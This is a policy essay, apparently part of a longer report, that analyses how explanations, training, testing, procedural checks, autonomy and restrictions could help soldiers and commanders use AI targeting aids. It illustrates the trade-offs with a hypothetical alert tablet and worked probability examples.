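Wood and Kwik and Van Engers disagree less about what to tell people during combat than their conclusions suggest. Kwik and Van Engers think it would be unreasonable and inefficient to demand an analysis of the algorithm when lives are at stake. They want developers to make the model interpretable during design, and testers to pass on its weaknesses and issue instructions on where not to use it. The commander then needs a reasonable understanding of how the system will work in that situation, which is close to what Wood asks of a handler.

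Part of the remaining dispute is about what "explanation" means. Wood mostly means an account of why the AI reached a decision. Sullivan also includes the facts behind a recommendation, such as the images and reports that identified a building as a depot. Konaev and colleagues define it more broadly still, to include a system's strengths, weaknesses and future behaviour, so their definition covers much of what Wood wants handlers to learn. People who define the word differently can disagree about whether operators need explanations even when they want to give operators the same information.

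The Vincennes case shows the confusion. Wood argues that explainability would not have prevented the disaster, because the crew's problem was poor teaming with the Aegis system and with each other. That is plausible if explainability means an account of how Aegis processed its data. But a display showing that the airliner was climbing might have helped, and many people would call such a display more transparent.

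Other disagreements are about facts. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque system could violate the law, partly because testers could not give adequate guarantees about its behaviour. Wood thinks that thorough testing and training can make an opaque system predictable enough to use. Trials could help settle this by comparing how well testers with and without explanations predict a model's failures in new conditions. Researchers could also measure whether units given explanations receive less training or check less, as Wood fears.

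### What each person needs

In *Risks to IHL Compliance* (2026), Kwik distinguishes developers, evaluators, commanders and operators. This section adds investigators and groups developers and evaluators together as testers, which gives four kinds of user with very different needs.

| User | Question | Time available | What could answer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Is this label right? | Seconds | One fact to compare with the scene, the date of the evidence, or a warning that conditions differ from those in testing |
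| Commander | Should the unit use this system here, and would this attack be lawful? | Minutes in a fast engagement, days for a planned mission | Error rates in similar conditions, known weaknesses, and the evidence behind the recommendation |
| Tester | What makes the model fail, and can we fix it? | Weeks or months | Heat maps, counterfactuals and similar examples, checked by changing the input |
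| Investigator | What caused this result, and who could have prevented it? | Weeks or months | Saved inputs, the exact model, a record of the screen, and the decisions people made |

The times are approximate, and one person may have more than one of these roles. A soldier reading an alert on a tablet is an operator, but may also be the person who decides to attack. Sari cites the British military manual, under which even individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative are responsible for precautions.

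Somebody has to translate a tester's explanation before it can help an operator. For example, a heat map showing that a model depends on shadows might become an instruction not to use the tablet within an hour of sunset. Kwik and Van Engers blame the Patriot shootdowns partly on this kind of failure, because too little effort went into finding the system's weaknesses during design and its crews did not know about them.

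*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* suggests that commanders should show "appropriate care", which means making conscious decisions informed by the system's function, their training on it, the target, the surroundings and the law. A commander could meet this standard without being able to explain any individual label, but would need to know where the system tends to fail.

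### After an incident

States have to do more than punish people after a violation of the law of war. Kwik and Van Engers explain that they must also act to prevent a repeat, which usually means finding the cause. For a wrong label on the tablet, investigators would need a log containing:

- the video and other data that the model received, with the times;
- the version of the model and the alert threshold;
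- everything the soldier's screen displayed;
- what the soldier pressed, and when.

Investigators with a saved copy of the model could run it again and change one input at a time. If the hostile label disappeared when they removed a database entry about a nearby depot, they would know the label had depended on that entry. This test would be better evidence than an untested explanation on the soldier's screen. It works only if they can reproduce the original conditions, which is harder if the software uses randomness or has kept learning. Kwik and Van Engers also point out that some weapons destroy themselves on hitting the target, so their data would have to be stored elsewhere.

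A log can't show what the soldier understood. It might prove that "Latest image used: 2013" was on the screen for four seconds, but not that the soldier read it or had time to act on it.

Proving a crime is harder than finding a cause. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof that a defendant meant to bring about a result or knew that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. Somebody who honestly accepted a wrong label would rarely have had that intent or knowledge.

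Kwik and Van Engers describe an American case in which a court convicted a trader, Michael Coscia, of using an algorithm to manipulate a market. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program to do this. If he had asked only for profit and the program had learned on its own to manipulate the market, his intent would have been much harder to prove. The case suggests that investigators should keep the instructions people gave to developers as well as the model's outputs.

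Explanations can also affect who is blamed. Kwik and Van Engers worry that opacity protects users and designers, who can say they could not have foreseen the result. If the algorithm is interpretable, a court can more easily blame a user who knew, or should have known, about the risk. They see this as an advantage, but it could be unfair to the soldier with the tablet. A lawyer can say that the soldier saw the reason on the screen and accepted it, even though 12 seconds was too short a time to check it.

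Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not solve the lack of explainability, because a person without the information to judge a recommendation cannot make up for what the software leaves unexplained. Mimran's *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War* nevertheless insists on a human in the decision loop as a way to deal with the problem. Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) criticizes the idea that the mere presence of a human who authorizes an attack is the central safeguard.

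Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, also warns that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security, but expects responsibility to stay with commanders and operators. She gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer controls the aircraft better than they can, but are still responsible for the aircraft. This seems fair because the Navy has told pilots when to trust the computer, whereas the soldier may not have been told when to trust the tablet.

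Wood looks for responsibility earlier, in the decision to deploy a weapon. In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Wood argues that some person is almost always clearly responsible for that decision and for what follows from it. In a later article, Wood adds that limits on targets and operations, set before launch, can keep responsibility clear even for weapons that nobody supervises. Wood's argument would direct attention to whoever approved the tablet's use on that road.

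Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly objects to separating "human error" from the AI systems that shape how people process intelligence. It argues that the duty to verify targets should include precautions to ensure the AI is accurate and reliable. Investigators would then need records of who set the time limit and the alert threshold, who had seen the test results, and who decided what to tell the soldier. A log from the tablet alone would detail the soldier's decision but include none of this.

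## What are the alternatives, and how do they compare?

When an AI explains its advice, the soldier still has to judge that advice while making the decision. Armed forces can instead do more beforehand, by training soldiers on a system's errors, testing where it performs well, or giving it tasks that people can easily check. They can also change the procedures for using it, let it decide within set limits, or ban some uses.

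### Practising on the system's mistakes

Training saves time because soldiers learn before the mission. The US Army devised one suitable method, the after-action review, in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after exercises. They discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, cite a pooled analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit from such reviews. They adapted the method so that one person can assess an AI system. For each decision, the person says what should happen next, watches what the AI does, sees its explanation, and describes why it acted that way and what it should change.

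In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested the method in an experiment partly funded by DARPA. Their 65 participants had played strategy games but had never taken an AI class. They watched a replay of an AI losing a StarCraft II game and looked for flaws in its reasoning at two points. Everyone saw the same explanation, a diagram of moves the AI had considered and the results it had predicted. The diagram contained ten known flaws, such as a prediction that a building would produce two units in a round when it could produce only one.

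| | With the review | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten known flaws found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that identified a known flaw) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People without the review found less than one flaw in ten on average, despite having a detailed explanation. The review roughly tripled that share and also raised precision, so people were not just reporting everything they saw. Those with the review still missed more than three quarters of the flaws, even though the researchers had exaggerated some to make them easier to find. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short for the task, which probably lowered both groups' scores.

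Even so, participants had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision, 50 to 200 times as long as the soldier with the tablet. Those using the review also spent longer on the task, which may explain some of their advantage. The experiment did not test whether they later made better choices about when to rely on the AI.

Experience with a system does not teach people enough by itself. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 124 people tried to predict an AI's next move at 14 points in a simpler game. The researchers found no evidence that people improved as they went along, with or without explanations. They concluded that explanations are a form of education and that people need a process for learning from them.

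Instructors can also show soldiers errors that they would rarely meet in the field. If the tablet makes a dangerous mistake on one mission in 100, an instructor can include it ten times in an afternoon's exercise. The soldiers would then have to learn how rare the mistake is on real missions, or they might start rejecting correct labels.

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a CSET report, recommends combining classroom teaching with practical experience, and having people who use AI in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop judgement through practice and can lose it by habitually deferring to software. If so, units should sometimes train without the software.

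All this takes instructors' and soldiers' time, and units have to repeat some of it whenever the software changes. The main weakness is that instructors can only teach soldiers about errors that somebody has already found.

### Testing and operating limits

A unit can decide from test results where to use a system, so that soldiers don't have to work this out from individual labels. A test record for the tablet might support using alerts on paved roads in daylight but not in snow. If the commander applies those limits before the mission, the soldier doesn't have to spend any of the 12 seconds on them.

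A single accuracy figure isn't enough because it doesn't show when a system fails. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* describes a system that is 90 percent accurate overall but always fails in poor visibility. This could happen if visibility was poor in 10 percent of the tests and the system made no mistakes in the rest. On a mission with poor visibility half the time, the same system would be 50 percent accurate.

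Changes in terrain and weather can make even a detailed record misleading. *Trusting AI*, a US Army War College report (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a model trained only on tanks in the desert that then has to recognize one partly covered in snow. Probasco and colleagues warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston might do poorly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

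An enemy can cause failures deliberately. Pfaff and colleagues describe how it might change the appearance of its equipment, or tamper with training data so that the model fails to detect a whole class of target. Unlike bad weather, which affects many vehicles, an enemy will hide the ones it most wants to protect, so a model could keep a high average accuracy while missing the most important targets.

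Software updates also make a system's past record less reliable, because an update can fix one error and introduce another. According to Brookings, systems that keep learning may change so much that earlier tests no longer apply. Continuous testing would help but is slow and expensive, and there is no agreed standard for how much is enough.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, argues that neither operators nor current systems can consistently spot these failures as they happen. That seems right for a single alert, since the model may be just as confident when it is wrong. But a unit can notice repeated mistakes. Suppose tests found that 90 percent of alerts were correct, and the commander suspends the tablet if five or more of the first 20 alerts in a new area turn out to be wrong. If each alert is equally likely to be wrong and the errors are unrelated,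 the rule works as follows.

| Actual share of alerts that are correct | Chance that the rule suspends the tablet |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 4% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 32% | More than 99% |

This rule would quickly stop soldiers from relying on the tablet on a road where only 32 percent of alerts are correct, and it would often catch a smaller decline. But the unit has to find out what all 20 vehicles really were, and should do so before acting on the alerts. The rule also cannot detect hostile vehicles that trigger no alert.

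Tests need to include the soldiers as well as the software. Hood argues for measuring the accuracy of the joint decision, because good results for a model do not guarantee good results for the people using it. For the tablet, that means trials on realistic roads, with the 12-second limit and vehicles whose identity the testers know. Such testing is still limited. The newsletter article *AI at War* summarizes an argument by two CSIS researchers that the Pentagon has no systematic framework for comparing AI systems, and it reports that defence benchmarks make up only about 2 percent of AI evaluation efforts.

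Claims about testing can also influence people more than they should, as the West Point cadets' response to a supposedly well-tested adviser showed.

### Simpler models and narrower tasks

Giving a system a smaller job can make its output easier to check. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, mention software that uses an image to work out which areas a sniper can see. They are more sceptical of software that predicts what people will do. An enemy's next decision doesn't follow well-understood physical laws the way a ballistic missile's path does.

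A narrower system might display "vehicle stopped, long object on roof" on the tablet and leave the soldier to decide whether the vehicle is hostile. The soldier could check those visible facts, but would also have more to decide, and 12 seconds might not be enough time.

Changing the wording can make a prediction easier to assess. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues contrast saying there is a 90 percent chance of an uprising with saying unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same warning signs. The second version directs attention to the past cases, so a commander can ask how many there were and whether they resemble the present one.

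A simpler model can lead to better decisions than a more accurate complex one if its users catch enough of its errors. Suppose a complex model labels 85 of 100 vehicles correctly and a simple one labels 75 correctly. Soldiers catch only 3 of the complex model's 15 errors because its reasons are hard to check, but they catch 15 of the simple model's 25. If they never overrule a correct label, they make 88 right decisions with the complex model and 90 with the simple one. If they caught only 12 of the simple model's errors, they would make 87 right decisions with it, fewer than with the complex model.

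This assumes that simpler models are less accurate. Brookings describes this trade-off, but some teams in DARPA's programme found that their more explainable models were also more accurate. A force should therefore test both kinds of model before giving up accuracy for simplicity.

The vehicle-choice experiments support making outputs checkable, since people did best when they could compare the system's calculation with a map. But many still accepted wrong advice. A simple rule may also be easier for an enemy to work out and evade.

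A system adopted for a narrow task can also end up being used for broader ones. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues worry about language-model products marketed as a "battle buddy" that can analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to vehicles. A unit might test such a product's summaries and then start relying on its untested tactical advice.

### Changing the procedure

An armed force can require somebody to confirm a label using different evidence. This works best when the second source is unlikely to make the same mistake. On the road where 32 percent of alerts are correct, a label has a 68 percent chance of being right if an independent second sensor confirms it.

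Now suppose the confirmation comes from an analyst who has already seen the label. Like the sensor, the analyst confirms 90 percent of the hostile vehicles but, influenced by the label, also confirms 60 percent of the harmless ones, three times the sensor's rate. The chance that a confirmed label is right is then

(0.32 × 0.90) / (0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.60) = 0.288 / 0.696 = 0.41.

Both procedures add a second check, but only the independent check makes the label more likely to be right than wrong. Requiring two signatures can therefore give false reassurance if both people look at the same screen.

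Asking people to record a judgement before they see the advice is a simpler way to protect their independence. In the experiment with imaginary sick aliens, people who did this under time pressure followed bad advice less often, but the extra step took longer than the soldier has for the whole decision. In the after-action method, people also commit themselves before the AI acts. Its developers say this seemed to keep participants engaged, but they did not test that step separately.

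Commanders can also limit the tempo. Ten reviewers working eight hours each, at 20 minutes per target, can assess 240 targets a day. If the software proposes 1,000, the commander has to add reviewers, leave 760 for later or accept shorter reviews. Probasco and colleagues recommend matching the speed and number of decisions to the risk and to the quality of the decision process. They warn that organizations may instead use AI's speed to justify using fewer people.

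Slower decisions are a disadvantage when a target is about to move or attack. This matters less for planned strikes on buildings, where an hour's delay may make little difference. An extra check before the Minab strike would have been much more practical than one during a missile attack on a ship.

The CSET report also asks commanders to set the time, place and circumstances in which people may use a system. They should be able to reverse that permission, and should change or end it when conditions would affect the AI's performance. For the tablet, a commander's order might include the following criteria:

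- Soldiers may use alerts only on the tested roads, in daylight and with the approved software version.
- A second sensor must confirm a label before anyone recommends an attack.
- The unit must stop using alerts if the video is delayed or five of the last 20 alerts were wrong.

Probasco and colleagues propose that units recertify regularly, document harmful incidents and appoint an officer responsible for AI safety. These measures would make it more likely that what one soldier learns about an error reaches the next one.

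Procedures fail when people follow them only on paper. Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, notes that commanders who follow an AI's mistaken advice can say they used the best tool available, while those who trust their own judgement and are wrong may look negligent. Requiring written reasons only for rejecting advice strengthens this incentive to follow the AI. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's proposed audits of command reasoning could help if commanders also had to explain why they accepted advice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also recommend keeping a non-digital fallback so that units can continue without the system.

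### Giving the machine more of the decision

Greater autonomy can save time by removing human review of each case. People still decide beforehand where, when and against what the system may act. For example, the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System can fire autonomously, but Probasco and colleagues report that crews may enable this setting only under strict conditions and after following a well-known protocol.

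The best evidence for this approach comes from experiments on tasks such as face matching and luggage screening, in which people using a reliable aid often did worse than the aid alone. If testing shows that human review makes the results less accurate, removing it could improve average accuracy as long as conditions stay the same.

A lack of time alone does not justify automation. ExecutiveGov's *Army Seeks to Advance Human-AI Synergy With Theoretical Construct* reports that Army researchers have compared people and AI using the certainty of the information, the time available and the complexity of the problem. A missile flying towards a ship is a relatively clear threat that leaves little time to respond. A car near a checkpoint may leave just as little time, but the driver's intent can be hard to infer, so automation makes much more sense for the missile.

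The Army Research Laboratory's Privileged Sensing Framework is a less drastic way to reduce reliance on human approval. It treats a person as "a special class of sensor" (ARL Public Affairs, 2017, *Army Study Reveals New Findings on Human-Autonomy Interaction*). Software combines the person's input with information from machines, giving more weight to whichever is more capable in the current situation. Amar Marathe, one of its developers, argues that older designs use people as a safeguard but ignore how much fatigue and attention affect them.

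A simple version of this idea could use Bayes' rule:

*odds that the vehicle is hostile* = *initial odds* × *weight of the model's answer* × *weight of the soldier's answer*

Suppose half of the vehicles are hostile, and the model correctly identifies 80 percent of the hostile ones and 80 percent of the harmless ones. Suppose also that its errors are unrelated to the soldier's. The model labels a vehicle hostile, but the soldier calls it harmless.

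| Soldier's usual accuracy | Odds that the vehicle is hostile | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% when rested | (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.44 | 31% |
| 65% when exhausted | (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.35 / 0.65) = 2.15 | 68% |

The combined system would accept the rested soldier's answer and reject the exhausted soldier's, although both gave the same answer. This is sensible if the system can measure their accuracy correctly. If it misclassifies a calm soldier as inattentive, it may reject the answer of the only person who has recognized a family's car.

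*The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018) reports greater accuracy and throughput in simulations, but calls the simulations a proof of concept. The Army says later studies applied the approach to driving, target detection and command. Marathe expected a general version to offer major benefits in about 20 years.

The Army also says the framework keeps the human as the central authority. That can be true if people set the goals and the software only combines estimates, but not if the software can overrule a soldier's refusal to attack. A soldier may refuse because an attack would be unlawful or unwise, even if the vehicle is hostile, so it would be a mistake to treat the refusal as just another estimate of what the vehicle is.

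The main danger of greater autonomy is that nobody catches an error when the system operates outside the conditions people planned for. Patriot's automatic default was better suited to missile attacks than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Wood's argument that predictability matters more than explanation therefore holds only if the system is well tested and its limits are enforced.

### Restricting uses that nobody can check

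ARI argues that automation bias and short decision times turn human supervision into rubber-stamping. That argument could support two opposite policies. An armed force could remove the ineffective supervision if the system is reliable enough alone, but should stop using the system for that task if it isn't.

Soldiers who catch only some of the tablet's wrong labels can make more errors than if they ignored it. On the road where 32 of 100 alerts are correct, suppose they accept 90 percent of the correct labels and 50 percent of the wrong ones. They would miss about 3 hostile vehicles and accept 34 wrong labels, for a total of about 37 errors. Ignoring every alert would miss 32 hostile vehicles but accept no wrong labels, so using the tablet is worse if both errors are equally bad.

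The tablet would be worth using on this road only if missing a hostile vehicle were at least 1.2 times as bad as accepting a wrong label. A commander more worried about killing civilians should turn the alerts off. A practical way to test whether a check is adequate is therefore to see if soldiers using the system do better, under the real time limit, than soldiers without it. Testers should measure the harm from each kind of error as well as the number of errors.

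CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends limiting AI's role in decision-making to preserve human judgement, and committing to restraint in some offensive operations that use or target AI. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons is stricter but would not cover software that only advises. The think tank IAPS considers this a serious gap. Its *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that such software shapes the available choices before a person sees them, so leaving the final choice to a human does not necessarily preserve human judgement.

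Restricting a use of AI prevents all the errors of that use, but also gives up its benefits. Soldiers without alerts may miss a real attack, and commanders may replace a banned system with a method that harms more civilians. States may also define "adequate check" too loosely or break the rule when they are losing. No experiments show how well states would follow such restrictions during a war.

Militaries can restrict the use of AI in targeting and still use it for other work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that decision support software can help with many other problems involving large amounts of varied data. An error in a supply plan can still be dangerous, but staff usually have more time to find it than they do in targeting.

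### Comparing the approaches

Researchers have not tested all these measures against each other with the same soldiers and equipment, so the comparison below combines evidence with judgement about how each would work.

| Approach | Time needed during the decision | Errors addressed | Dependence on user skill | In new conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-centred design, including explanations | Seconds to read, often more to check | Confusing displays and mistakes visible in the evidence | High when users must judge the advice | The screen may remain easy to use while the labels become unreliable |
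| Training on errors | Little | Known types of mistake | High, though training improves that skill | Soldiers may not recognize new errors |
| Testing and operating limits | Almost none if applied beforehand | Using a system where it performs poorly | Low for soldiers, high for testers | Old results may no longer apply |
| Simpler models or narrower tasks | Seconds, and sometimes more work for the user | Mistakes in visible facts or calculations | Moderate to high | Rules can fail, but people may find the cause more easily |
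| Procedural checks | Seconds to hours | Mistakes that another source can catch, and haste | Moderate | They still help if the other source remains reliable |
| More autonomy, or weighted human input | Little or none | Slow or inconsistent human decisions | Low for operators, high for those setting limits | Errors can spread quickly if nothing stops the system |
| Restriction | None | All errors from the forbidden use | Low for operators | The rule still applies, but so does the loss of benefits |

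Training and explanations work especially well together. In the after-action experiment, everyone received the same explanations, and a structured review helped people learn more from them. Testers can also use explanations to look for weaknesses, then set operating limits based on what they find. For example, if heat maps suggest that the tablet relies on shadows, testers can check its accuracy near sunset and tell commanders the result.

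Procedural checks can make explanations more useful if they give people time and separate evidence. A soldier who reads the explanation before recording an answer may simply agree with it. Recording the answer first gives the soldier two judgements to compare.

A simple enough model needs no separate explanation, because its calculation is already visible. Greater autonomy removes the explanation given to the operator during the decision, but testers and investigators may still need one. A restriction that rules out a particular use removes both the system's advice in that use and the need to explain it.

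These measures also depend on each other. Commanders cannot set sensible limits on an autonomous system without test results, and a threshold for suspending the tablet is useful only if somebody records its errors. A force with little money should probably pay for realistic testing before more elaborate explanations, because the results also help it decide what to teach and when to stop using the system.

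### Is this just good human-centred design?

A defender of human-centred design could reply that it already includes training and procedure, since the ISO standard starts from the users and their tasks. A designer who learns that soldiers have only 12 seconds should do more than add a paragraph of explanation to the screen.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the wider field of human-systems integration, which goes beyond displays and considers people throughout design and implementation to improve the performance of the whole system. The report has a chapter on training and treats training and aids for team members as especially important. On this view, building a good interface without preparing its users would be bad human-centred design.

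The reply is largely right, and it means there is no need to choose between designing for soldiers and training them. But if human-centred design includes every measure that improves the result, a commander learns very little from hearing that it works. The commander still has to decide whether to spend the next month improving explanations, running field tests or training soldiers on failures.

Proposals also differ on which goal should come first. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that the focus in military AI should shift from model reliability to "cognitive fit" within teams of people and machines. Fit matters because soldiers who misunderstand a reliable model can still make poor decisions. But a comfortable, well-coordinated team can also act quickly on a wrong label, so its members need to know when the model has become unreliable.

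What to emphasise depends on the task. HCSS's *Policy Implications of the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization Framework* (2025) recommends that transparency for systems in orbit focus on validation and reliability, partly because failures could spread to other operators. For a map application that confuses its users, better symbols may help more. For the tablet on an unfamiliar road, the most urgent need is to find out how often its alerts are right.

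The remaining contrast is therefore mainly about priorities and authority. A design team can improve the alerts and show that soldiers understand them, but soldiers may still do better in tests without them. Somebody then needs the authority to turn the alerts off, even if the soldiers like them and the developers have already paid for them.
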